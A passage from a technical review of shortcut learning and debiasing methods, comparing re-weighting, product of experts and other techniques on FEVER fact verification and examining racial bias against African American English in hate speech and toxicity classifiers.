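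A claim-only BERT may give the correct label a high probability because it has learned the fact, in which case both methods reduce the weight of an example whose wording does not predict the label. Phrase counts do not have this weakness. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also uses a claim-only model, but does not change the training loss. It trains the claim-only model separately from a model that takes both the claim and the evidence, and subtracts the first model's output from the second's when classifying a claim.

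Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported these accuracies for BERT:

| Training loss | Development set | Symmetric set | Gain over their baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 85.99 | 56.49 | |
| Re-weighting (score from the 2019 paper) | 84.6 | 61.6 | 5.1 |
| Debiased focal loss | 83.07 | 64.02 | 7.5 |
| Product of experts | 86.46 | 66.25 | 9.8 |

Product of experts looks best on both counts. Debiased focal loss lowers the development score by 2.9 points, which would be consistent with overcorrection, though other explanations are possible. The generated pairs would not reveal overcorrection, because reversing the shortcut raises the score on them. The development scores rule out a complete reversal in either model, since a classifier that ignored the evidence and reversed the shortcut could not get 83% of the development cases right.

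### Gains from different starting points

The 5.1-point gain credited to re-weighting is the difference between one team's debiased model and another team's baseline. Measured against the baseline from the same experiment, re-weighting gained 3.3 points in Schuster and colleagues' paper and 4.16 in the rerun. Even with the error in its favour, re-weighting gains less than product of experts.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, repeated the experiment with a different bias-only model. They used TinyBERT, a network with 4 million parameters that sees the claim and the evidence but is too small to do much beyond picking up shortcuts. Five years later, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, reran product of experts as a baseline for a method of their own. All the models in this table are BERT-base:

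| Source | Ordinary training | Method | Debiased | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, paper | 58.3 | re-weighting | 61.6 | 3.3 |
| Schuster and colleagues, rerun | 57.5 | re-weighting | 61.6 | 4.2 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 56.5 | product of experts | 66.3 | 9.8 |
| Sanh and colleagues | 55.1 | product of experts, TinyBERT | 60.0 | 4.8 |
| Korakakis and colleagues | 55.9 | product of experts | 61.9 | 6.0 |

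Ordinary BERT's accuracy ranges from 55.1% to 58.3%, a spread about as large as the gain that Schuster and colleagues first reported. Some of this spread comes from random seeds. Across six runs, Sanh and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.3 points for their debiased model. The small test set adds to the uncertainty. If the 717 pairs were independent, an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of 1.8 points, but they come in groups of three that share sentences, so the true standard error may well be higher. Two methods tested on the same pairs share much of this error, but a gain of 3 or 4 points from a single run is still weak evidence.

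The problem persists. *UNMASK* (2026) uses product of experts as a baseline on HANS, a language-inference test with pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but where one does not follow from the other. On one category of these pairs, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 9.5% to 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points over three seeds.

Korakakis and colleagues' rerun is probably the best single check on product of experts, because one team ran the baseline and the method five times each. The method gained 6.0 points, well below the original 9.8, and lost 1.9 points on the development set, where Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had a small gain. Its debiased score of 61.9 is almost the same as re-weighting's 61.6 in Schuster's rerun. It is therefore unclear whether replacing phrase counts with a bias-only model helps at all on the Symmetric set. A fair comparison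 would require running both methods with the same code and seeds.

Copying errors make the published comparisons less reliable. Sanh and colleagues list a score of 57.46 under Schuster's name and label it a product of experts, but that number is the average for BERT trained without weights. The re-weighted average is 61.62, which is higher than the best result in their table for their own method, 59.95. They also give 84.46 as the development score for Karimi Mahabadi's product of experts, where the table above has 86.46. Their figure would mean that the method lowers the development score by 1.5 points, when the table above shows no reduction.

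*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 65.6 for "example reweight" and cites Schuster and colleagues for it. But the method *DBR* describes first trains a biased model and then uses its predictions, so the score is not for weights computed from phrases.

### Two versions of the test

Schuster and colleagues later released a second version of the Symmetric set with new cases, split into 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing. The first version had no development set, so anyone tuning a setting such as γ for it would have had to use the test data.

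Scores on the two versions are not comparable. Li and colleagues tested the same BERT on both and got 55.1% on the first and 63.1% on the second, a difference larger than the gain from most debiasing methods. The second version probably includes the original FEVER pairs. The number of pairs in each of its two parts is divisible by four, unlike the first version's 717. Also, if BERT still gets 55.1% of the new pairs right, it would need to get about 87% of the original pairs right to score 63.1% overall, which is close to its 85.6% accuracy on the development set.

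*Zero-shot Fact Verification by Claim Generation* (2021) reports much smaller drops on the Symmetric set than the 28 points in Schuster's rerun. Its supervised BERT lost 11.4 points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall, and its RoBERTa, a BERT variant with more thorough pre-training, lost 9.6. Differences in the test version and the training setup may each explain part of the gap.

### Scores since 2025

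Li and colleagues' own method, DBR, identifies the words that contribute most to a prediction, masks them, and penalises the model if its prediction changes. To avoid masking words that matter, the better variant masks more often in examples that are easy for a bias-only model. This variant scores 59.2% on the first version of the Symmetric set and 66.4% on the second, gains of 4.1 and 3.3 points over their BERT. The variant that always masks shows no gain on the first version. An earlier method, DCT, has the highest scores in their comparison, 63.3% and 68.4%.

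InterpoLL, the method that Korakakis and colleagues propose, does better. It uses TinyBERT to find the training examples for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label. For each remaining example, it picks one of these with the same label and mixes the two internal representations, giving the picked example a random weight between 0 and 50%. BERT trained this way scores 68.7% on what is evidently the first version of the Symmetric set, 12.8 points above the baseline, and loses only 0.6 points on the development set.

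They changed the representations because weighting methods mostly affect how the last layer uses them. They tested how easily a separate probe could recover shortcut features from models trained on MNLI, a language-inference dataset. On a scale where higher means easier, word overlap between the two sentences scored 2.9 after ordinary training and 3.9 after product of experts. Judging by its test scores, the debiased model relied less on the shortcut, even though the information was more accessible inside it.

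Larger models start from a higher score. With ordinary training, Korakakis and colleagues got these accuracies on the Symmetric set:

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary training | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 350 million | 64.7 | 69.2 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| ELECTRA-large | 340 million | 70.5 | 78.4 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 71.8 | 78.9 |
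| T5-3B | 3 billion | 72.4 | 79.7 |

Model size explains only part of the difference in scores. ELECTRA-large scores 5 points higher than BERT-large although it is no bigger, and T5-3B scores less than a point higher than T5-large with four times the parameters. With ordinary training, even the largest model misclassifies more than a quarter of the pairs. None of these models is current, but the gain from InterpoLL does not shrink as the models get better.

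A system with a different design had already scored slightly higher. *ProoFVer* (2021) describes a system that writes a step-by-step proof in a simple logic of language. It scores 81.7% on the Symmetric set, 13.2 points above the next best model in the comparison.

### Large language models

Recent studies of large language models mostly use other tests, but they are relevant to the same question. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) include Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, among their fact-checkers. They use only true and false claims from FEVER, in equal numbers, so guessing scores 50%. The model scores 82.8% when fine-tuned on claims alone and 90.3% when fine-tuned with the correct evidence, a gain of only 7.5 points.

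Give-away phrases probably explain less of this than they did for BERT. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B scores 75.3%. Its pre-training data may have included FEVER, or it may generally tend to reject negated claims, but the simplest explanation is that it has learned many of the facts. Fine-tuning on the claims adds 7.5 points. Some of that gain must come from learning what the task requires, and the rest could well come from the phrases.

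*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether such models need the evidence. The researchers ask a model for a verdict and the sentences that justify it, delete those sentences, and ask again, for several rounds. A model that depends on the evidence should switch to NOT ENOUGH INFO, but the off-the-shelf models they tested often kept their verdict. In one FEVER case, Llama-3-8B correctly judged that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the researchers deleted the sentence that said so, the model gave the same verdict and cited an unrelated sentence.

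A model can reasonably keep its verdict after one deletion, because another sentence in the text may support it. FEVER's annotators recorded enough evidence to settle each claim, but not all of it. Accuracy levelling off above zero as the deletions continued is better evidence, and Deng and colleagues attribute it to knowledge from pre-training. Their test does not rule out reliance on give-away phrases, since the claim keeps its wording in every round. However, models not fine-tuned on FEVER have had less opportunity to learn these phrases.

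Fine-tuning still helps when a dataset's claims reveal the label. Usmanova and colleagues fine-tuned Longformer, a relative of BERT for long texts, on the claims in ClimateCheck. Without evidence, it classified 61.8% of the test claims correctly, more than the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning. It also beat the two leading systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition. Giving the Llama models retrieved evidence lowered their accuracy because much of that evidence was poor. Across the models they tested, replacing retrieved evidence with the correct passages raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, so these models do use good evidence.

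Language models of this size thus still answer without using the evidence, but they now seem to rely mainly on memorized facts rather than on phrases. Re-weighting by phrase does not address that. It has no effect on a model used without fine-tuning, and in a fine-tuned one it balances the wording of the claims but does not change the facts about Queen that the model has memorized. Deng and colleagues instead train on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once with the evidence removed and NOT ENOUGH INFO as the correct answer. Models trained this way depended more on the evidence than those with standard fine-tuning.

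## Hate speech detection and African American English

Hate speech datasets also contain give-away phrases, and a classifier that relies on them can harm the people it should protect. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English, common among Black Americans, with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. If its everyday words appear mostly in tweets labelled abusive, a classifier can learn to treat the dialect as a sign of abuse. In *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020), Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi tried to weaken this link by applying Schuster's weights unchanged to BERT classifiers of tweets.

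### The tweets and their give-away phrases

Mozafari and colleagues used two training sets. The Waseem dataset, which merges two overlapping collections from 2016, has 19,697 tweets, of which 10.7% are labeled racism, 21.2% sexism and 68.1% neither. The Davidson dataset has 24,783 tweets, of which 5.8% are labeled hate, 77.4% offensive and 16.8% neither. Its builders searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced lexicon of hate speech, and had crowd workers label a sample of the results. This search helps explain why five in six of the tweets are labeled hateful or offensive.

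The bigrams with the highest LMI reflect how people collected the tweets. In the Waseem dataset, the bigrams for racism refer to Islam and Muslims, because most of the racist tweets are anti-Muslim, and those for sexism contain words like "women", "feminism" and "sexist". In the Davidson dataset, racial and homophobic slurs are associated with the "hate" label, and insults such as the b-word with the "offensive" label.

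Some of these words are ordinary in AAE. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) distinguishes two spellings of the n-word. The form ending in "-er" is generally a racist epithet, while African Americans typically use the form ending in "-a" innocuously.

*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) used a dialect model to find 4,878 AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset. Annotators had marked 98% of them as hateful or offensive, compared with 80% of the tweets in Standard American English. That leaves only about 100 harmless AAE tweets. Weights that balanced harmful and harmless tweets within the AAE group would reduce its effective sample size to roughly 380. Schuster's weights balance bigrams rather than dialects, but the same shortage affects any phrase that appears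 mainly in AAE.

### Comparing how often classifiers flag each dialect

Before anyone tried re-weighting, Davidson and colleagues found that classifiers trained on such data flag AAE more often. They trained a simple classifier, logistic regression on word counts, on each of five Twitter datasets, including the Davidson dataset and both parts of the Waseem dataset. They then ran the classifiers on other tweets, which they had sorted by dialect.

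Davidson and colleagues sorted the tweets with a language model by Blodgett and colleagues, who had matched 59.2 million geolocated tweets with census data on the population of the surrounding area. From these data, the model learned which words go with which demographic group. Davidson and colleagues kept users whose language was, according to the model, on average at least 80% Black-associated and at most 10% Hispanic- and Asian-associated. They selected users of White-associated language in the same way. This gave 1.1 million AAE-aligned and 14.5 million White-aligned tweets. The names describe the language and not the author, since many African Americans do not write in AAE and some people who do are not African American.

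Nobody had labelled these tweets for hate, so only the rates at which a classifier flags each group can be compared:

group rate ratio = share of AAE-aligned tweets flagged / share of White-aligned tweets flagged

The ratio was significantly above 1 for nine of the 11 negative classes across the five classifiers. With the Davidson dataset, the ratio was 2.6 for hate (4.9% against 1.9%) and 2.7 for offensive (17.3% against 6.5%).

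Part of this difference comes from the n-word ending in "-a", which appears in 2.25% of AAE-aligned tweets and 0.15% of White-aligned ones. The classifier labelled 58% of the AAE-aligned tweets containing it as hate, and 65% of the White-aligned ones. By these figures, the word accounts for about 40% of the gap in hate rates. Without those tweets, the hate rate for AAE-aligned tweets would still be about 2.0 times the rate for White-aligned ones, so other words or features of the dialect must explain the rest.

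The ratio compares how often a classifier flags each group's tweets, not how often it flags them wrongly. Suppose a classifier flags 300 of 10,000 AAE-aligned tweets and 100 of 10,000 White-aligned ones, a ratio of 3. If it also flags 200 harmless tweets in each group, the ratio falls to 500/300, or about 1.7, although the classifier has become worse for both groups. A ratio of 1 is not necessarily right either, since the groups may differ in how often they post abuse. Davidson and colleagues expected more racism in the White-aligned tweets because African Americans are often its targets.

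The test is also somewhat circular. The dialect model identifies AAE from word frequencies, so it may rely on some of the same words that the classifiers use to identify abuse. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this could contribute to the disparity.

### What re-weighting changed

Mozafari and colleagues took 10,000 tweets from each group and classified them with BERT, trained with and without the weights. Each cell gives the value before and after re-weighting:

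| Class | AAE-aligned (%) | White-aligned (%) | Group rate ratio | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism (Waseem) | 4.9 → 2.8 | 0.5 → 0.7 | 10.6 → 3.7 | 4.4 → 2.1 |
| Sexism (Waseem) | 16.2 → 23.5 | 5.5 → 9.2 | 2.9 → 2.6 | 10.7 → 14.3 |
| Hate (Davidson) | 5.8 → 4.3 | 2.6 → 3.1 | 2.2 → 1.4 | 3.2 → 1.2 |
| Offensive (Davidson) | 36.0 → 19.3 | 14.3 → 10.6 | 2.5 → 1.8 | 21.7 → 8.7 |

All four ratios fell but stayed above 1. The largest absolute change was for the offensive label, where the rate for AAE-aligned tweets fell by almost half.

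For sexism, the ratio fell only because the White-aligned rate rose by a larger proportion than the AAE-aligned rate. The re-weighted classifier labelled more tweets from both groups as sexist, and the gap between the two rates widened by 3.6 points. Mozafari and colleagues write that re-weighting reduced the tendency to classify AAE tweets as sexist, but their table shows an increase. The share of AAE-aligned tweets assigned to either of the two negative Waseem classes rose from 21.1% to 26.3%.

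The rise may be a side effect of the weights, which move the labels toward equal shares and so favour those that make up less than a third of the data. The White-aligned rate rose for racism, sexism and hate, which are all below a third, and fell for offensive, which is far above it.

A rough calculation can separate this general shift from any change specific to the dialect. If re-weighting had multiplied the odds of a flag for the AAE-aligned group by the same factor as for the White-aligned group, the AAE-aligned rates would have been about 25% for sexism, 29% for offensive, 7% for racism and 7% for hate. The actual rates were 23.5%, 19.3%, 2.8% and 4.3%, respectively. This suggests that re-weighting considerably reduced the bias against AAE for offensive, racism and hate, but did little for sexism. A proper test would include a control model whose weights balance the labels but ignore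 the phrases.

The ratio of 10.6 for racism has a very small denominator, because the classifier assigned only about 0.5% of White-aligned tweets to that class. The ratio also seems to come from BERT more than from the data, since Davidson and colleagues' logistic regression had racism ratios of 0.5 and 1.0 on the two parts of the Waseem data. Mozafari and colleagues suspect that BERT learned to associate slurs with racism in pre-training, since most of the AAE tweets it labelled racist contained slurs. Even after re-weighting, BERT's ratio of 3.7 is much higher than the logistic regression's.

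Several details of the experiment make its results less certain:

- The rates may not be shares of flagged tweets. The published formula averages the classifier's probabilities, so a rate could fall because the classifier became less confident, without any tweet changing class.
- Mozafari and colleagues tried four ways of attaching an output layer to BERT and reported the one that worked best for reducing bias. This choice can exaggerate the benefit.
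- They do not report repeated runs with different random seeds for this test, although they trained their models ten times in an earlier experiment on the amount of training data.

The published t-values are also inconsistent with the rates. A t-value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error. Numbers between 0 and 1 cannot vary more than yes-or-no outcomes with the same average, so each pair of rates has a minimum t-value for a given sample size. With 10,000 tweets per group, the minimum for hate after re-weighting is about 4.5, but the table in PLOS ONE gives 1.8. A t-value of 1.8 would mean p ≈ 0.07, yet the table marks it as p < 0.001. Five of the eight t-values are below their minimum. If the rates are right, all the differences between the groups are too large to be explained by chance in which tweets were sampled. However, a t-test on tweets does not measure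 how much the rates would change if the model were trained again.

Part of the remaining bias may come from balancing only bigrams. In a sample of AAE-aligned tweets, Mozafari and colleagues counted the n-word ending in "-a" 450 times, but the most common bigram containing it occurred only 17 times. The word is spread over many rare bigrams, and if the training data is similar, many of these will have no counterexamples to re-weight. BERT could then still learn to associate the word itself with a label. Mozafari and colleagues similarly suggest that AAE contains words and phrases their weights do not cover.

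### The cost in F1

Re-weighting lowered the F1 score from 81 to 78 on the Waseem test set and from 91 to 86 on the Davidson test set. Mozafari and colleagues say the scores fell because the test sets come from the same collections as the training data, so the give-away phrases still lead to correct answers there. Schuster and colleagues gave the same explanation for their drop on FEVER, but for BERT that drop disappeared in the five-seed rerun.

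Label balance could explain why the tweet classifiers did worse. Re-weighting pushes the labels toward equal shares, which suits FEVER's balanced development set. But the Davidson test set is 77% offensive, like the training data, so re-weighting makes the training labels less like the test labels. The smaller effective sample size could also lower the score, as could losing the signal from words that do indicate hate.

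If the paper's explanation is right, the new errors should be concentrated in tweets whose give-away phrase points to the official label, and they should be rarer in a test set built to break that link, as the Symmetric set is for FEVER. People who know AAE could also relabel those tweets to check whether the re-weighted model's "errors" are really errors. The control with label-only weights would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the changed label mix.

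The F1 scores are also a poor measure of how well the classifiers detect hate. Mozafari and colleagues describe them as macro-averaged, which means that every class counts equally, but they are almost certainly weighted by class size. For the best Davidson classifier, the published table of correct and incorrect predictions gives a macro-F1 of 75 and a weighted F1 of 92, and the reported score is 92. The same check on the Waseem data gives 82 and 88, and the reported score is 88. Hate makes up less than 6% of the Davidson data, so it has little effect on the weighted score. The best Davidson classifier recognised only 42 of 142 hateful tweets and labelled 90 of the others as merely offensive. Hate detection could therefore have either improved or declined when the score fell from 91 to 86.

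### Measuring errors instead of flags

The most direct measure of harm to AAE speakers is the false positive rate, the share of their harmless tweets that a classifier flags. Measuring it requires tweets with reliable labels for both dialect and abuse. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, knew of no such dataset. One substitute they used was to treat a whole sample of AAE-aligned tweets as harmless, because abuse is rare among ordinary tweets. Under the same assumption, the rates for AAE-aligned tweets in Mozafari's test are estimates of the false positive rate. By these estimates, re-weighting cut false "offensive" flags from 36.0% to 19.3% but raised false "sexism" flags from 16.2% to 23.5%.

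Xia and colleagues tried adversarial training instead. A second network tries to recognise the dialect from the classifier's internal representation of a tweet, while the classifier learns to prevent this. They trained on the Founta dataset, a larger set of about 100,000 tweets, and the false positive rate for offensive language on its AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. On the Davidson dataset, the rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. But 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set were labelled hateful or offensive. Only 49 were harmless, so the rise amounts to about two tweets, and the test set is nearly useless for measuring false positives on AAE.

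Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several methods on the Founta data but left Mozafari's re-weighting for future work. They used RoBERTa-large and averaged the test scores over three runs. They also measured how often each model flagged tweets by authors who had stated their race. The rates are in percent:

| Training | False positives on AAE tweets | F1 | White authors flagged | Black authors flagged | Ratio |
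|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8 | 92.3 | 7.2 | 12.6 | 1.74 |
| Learned-Mixin | 16.1 | 92.3 | 7.5 | 12.6 | 1.67 |
| Only hard examples | 13.7 | 92.6 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 1.84 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7 | 91.6 | 6.9 | 10.6 | 1.53 |

Learned-Mixin is a variant of product of experts that learns how much to rely on the bias-only model for each example. Here the bias-only model used only the tweet's estimated dialect, and Learned-Mixin made little difference. Training on hard examples lowered the false positive rate on AAE tweets by 3 points, but the ratio between Black and White authors rose. Although the two measures come from different tweets, they show that a ratio can get worse while errors on AAE become less common.

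Correcting labels worked best. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in White-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label. They changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, and when they reviewed a sample of 50 changes, they agreed with 84%. They warn against using the procedure in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE.

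The success of relabelling suggests that some labels in hate speech data may be wrong, whereas negated claims in FEVER usually have the right label. Sap and colleagues had earlier found that annotators were less likely to call an AAE tweet offensive when they knew its dialect. Re-weighting cannot correct a wrong label, and it gives that label more influence if the tweet is a counterexample for one of its phrases.

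### When a word is legitimate evidence

A fact-checking model that has the evidence can safely ignore the phrase "did not", but a slur can be part of what makes a tweet hateful. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) therefore excludes words in a hate speech lexicon from its search for spurious features. The features it identifies include full stops, the "@" sign and the word "you", which are much easier to call spurious.

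Slurs differ in how strongly they indicate hate, so a blanket exemption for them goes too far. According to *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), which introduced the Davidson dataset, the n-word ending in "-er" is generally associated with hate speech, while the form ending in "-a" and the b-word appear in both hateful and merely offensive tweets. Annotators labeled only a small percentage of the tweets that matched the Hatebase lexicon as hate speech.

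Schuster's weights do not account for these distinctions. Giving a phrase equal weight under each label discards real evidence when the phrase contains an unambiguous slur, and can be too harsh on harmless phrases. "Good morning" was the most common bigram in Mozafari's sample of AAE-aligned tweets. If it were balanced over the three Davidson labels, two thirds of its weight would still fall on hateful or offensive tweets. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of all tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse, so equal shares are very far from what a moderation system would encounter on Twitter.

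How strongly a word suggests hate speech also depends on who uses it. Suppose that 2% of the AAE-aligned tweets containing the n-word ending in "-a" are hateful, compared with half of the White-aligned ones. These percentages are invented, but the word's frequencies in the two groups, 2.25% and 0.15% respectively, are real. If both groups post equally often, only 5% of all tweets with the word are hateful. The word alone is then weak evidence of hate speech, but combined with signs of the writer's dialect, it can be strong evidence in White-aligned tweets and almost none in AAE-aligned ones. A classifier that ignores dialect, as adversarial training encourages, can't make this distinction. A classifier that recognises AAE and flags the word less often there may be fairer.

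*HateCheck* (2020), a set of small tests for hate speech classifiers, has separate categories for hateful slurs and for reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves.

Language models that moderate posts from written instructions also fail to make the distinction reliably. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had annotated each post. No system's decisions reliably matched their annotations, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are about two years old, so newer ones may do better. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

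## Weights built on identity terms

Schuster and colleagues use the data to determine which phrases to balance. People can instead list the words that should not affect the label. For toxicity classifiers, identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim" or "woman" are obvious candidates. In one collection of Wikipedia comments, annotators marked 9.6% of all comments as toxic but 57.4% of those containing "gay". *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reports that models trained on biased data like this judged "She makes me happy to be gay" abusive.

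### Making group and label independent

The weights for this approach come from earlier work on decisions such as hiring. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give every example with group s and label c the weight

W(s, c) = P(s) · P(c) / P(s, c)

The numerator is the share of the data this combination would have if group and label were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. Their example has ten job applicants, five men and five women:

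| Applicants | Number | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, hired | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the unweighted data, employers hired 40% of the women and 80% of the men. After weighting, hired applicants make up 60% of the total weight in each group, the same as the overall hiring rate. The weights are calculated directly from four counts, without optimisation or a λ to choose. They also preserve the dataset's overall label proportions, whereas Schuster's objective pushes every phrase toward equal label shares.

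Hiding the group from the classifier often fails to remove bias. On US census data, Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree that predicted a high income 16.5 percentage points more often for men than for women. When the tree had no access to the sex attribute, the gap was 16.7 points, because other attributes correlate with sex. Deleting "gay" from a comment could fail in the same way if the surrounding words also reveal the topic.

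The fairness toolkit AIF360 includes these weights as a standard preprocessing step. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) proves that, under its assumptions, training on biased labels with its weights is equivalent to training on unbiased labels.

The formula simplifies to P(c) / P(c | s), the label's overall share divided by its share within the group. In the Wikipedia data, a toxic comment containing "gay" gets a weight of 0.096/0.574, or 0.17, and a non-toxic one gets 0.904/0.426, or 2.1. By Kish's formula, the 868 comments with "gay" then carry about as much information as 450 equally weighted ones. The weights of all other comments are within 3% of 1.

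### Treating the dataset as a biased selection

Zhang and colleagues arrive at the same kind of weight from an assumption about how the data came about. They imagine an ideal collection of comments, with distribution Q, in which the identity terms z in a comment carry no information about its label y. The real dataset, with distribution P, is a biased selection from this collection. They assume that a comment's chance of selection depends only on y and z and is never zero, and that selection does not change how common each identity is. Bayes' theorem then gives

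P(y | z) = Q(y) · P(selected | y, z) / P(selected)

and so the weight

w = Q(y) / P(y | z) = P(selected) / P(selected | y, z)

is high for combinations that are too rare in the real data and low for those that are too common. With these weights, the expected loss on the real data equals the ordinary expected loss on the ideal data. Zhang and colleagues set Q(y) to the label's share in the real dataset, which makes the formula identical to Kamiran and Calders'.

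The main assumption is strong. It implies that the toxic comments mentioning gay people in the dataset are typical of all such comments, which would be false if, for example, the collectors had searched for particular slurs. The ideal collection may also differ from the comments a moderation system receives. If people attack some groups more often than others, an identity term is weak but real evidence that a comment is toxic, and the weighting removes that evidence.

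With about 50 identity terms, most combinations are too rare for counts to give reliable estimates of P(y | z). Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate it with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. For the two larger datasets, z also includes the comment's length. The forest that scores a comment was not trained on it, so the comment's own label can't influence its weight.

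### Results against swapping and adding comments

Zhang and colleagues tested the weights on three datasets:

- Sexist Tweets has 12,097 tweets, 24.7% of them sexist. The alternative method was gender swapping, which adds 2,723 copies of tweets with words like "he" and "she" exchanged.
- Toxicity Comments has 159,686 Wikipedia comments. The alternative added 4,620 comments, chosen so that identity terms were less tied to toxicity.
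- Jigsaw Toxicity has 1.8 million comments from the Civil Comments platform, 8.0% of them toxic. The alternative added 15,249 comments taken from Toxicity Comments.

They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one. Random guessing gives 0.5. They calculated AUC on each dataset's test set and on about 77,000 sentences generated from templates such as "I am ⟨identity term⟩" and "I hate ⟨identity term⟩". Every term appears in the same templates, so the terms don't correlate with the labels.

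Two fairness metrics use the template sentences. The false positive equality difference (FPED) is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The false negative equality difference (FNED) is the same sum for the false negative rate, which is the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses. Lower values of both metrics indicate a fairer classifier.

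| Dataset | Training | AUC, own test set | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist Tweets | ordinary | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| | gender swapping | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| | weights | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Toxicity Comments | ordinary | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.413 | 3.673 |
| | added comments | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.294 | 3.073 |
| | weights | 0.956 | 0.961 | 4.798 | 2.491 |
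| Jigsaw Toxicity | ordinary | 0.928 | 0.993 | 3.088 | 3.317 |
| | added comments | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.180 | 3.111 |
| | weights | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.085 | 2.538 |

The sums are much larger for the last two datasets because they cover 50 groups instead of two. Per group, the average distance in false positive rate fell from 15 to 10 points on Toxicity Comments and from 6 to 0.2 points on Jigsaw. The weights do slightly better than adding comments and need no new data, but the evidence for a difference is weak. On Jigsaw, the two methods' fairness scores do not differ significantly, and the improvement in FNED over ordinary training is not significant either. For Toxicity Comments, Zhang and colleagues copied the comparison figures from an earlier paper and ran no significance test.

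On Sexist Tweets, swapping reduced both differences more than the weights did and lowered AUC less on the original test set. It did worse on the templates, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the assumption that swapped sentences make sense, giving "He gives birth" as a counterexample. But no model did well on the templates. A classifier with an AUC of 0.67 makes many mistakes, and one that gave every sentence the same answer would score zero, the best possible value, on both FPED and FNED.

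The Jigsaw result is more convincing, since the overall false positive rate on the templates fell from 3.5% to 0.1% and the share of missed toxic sentences did not rise. The template sentences are easy to classify, though, because wording such as "I hate" or "disgusting" determines the label. A classifier can therefore ignore the identity term without losing accuracy.

Part of the bias came from the pre-trained word vectors rather than the training labels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the vectors with a version edited to remove gender associations, FPED on Sexist Tweets fell from 0.147 to 0.049 without any weights, slightly lower than with weights and the original vectors. Using the edited vectors and weights together reduced it to 0.007. AUC on the original test set fell from 0.920 to 0.881.

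### What a list leaves out

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often terms appear in Jigsaw's toxic comments and in all its comments, before and after weighting. The figures are percentages of comments:

| Term | Toxic, before | All, before | Toxic, after | All, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 1.29 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| muslim | 1.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| white | 5.98 | 2.13 | 2.89 | 2.14 |
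| american | 2.70 | 2.11 | 2.76 | 2.13 |
| old | 2.62 | 2.18 | 2.63 | 2.18 |

The weights almost completely balanced "gay" and "muslim" but left "american" and "old" as unbalanced as before. This is probably because z for Jigsaw consists of the identities that annotators marked in each comment, which do not include nationality or age. Schuster's method would find words like "american" and "old" if they ranked high enough by LMI, but a short list is easier to balance almost exactly than thousands of phrases. A list also lets people leave out slurs.

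Identity terms do not cover dialect either, because most of the everyday AAE words that classifiers mistake for abuse do not name a group. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) reports more false positives on AAE even after the researchers rebuilt the training set to remove what they call representation bias.

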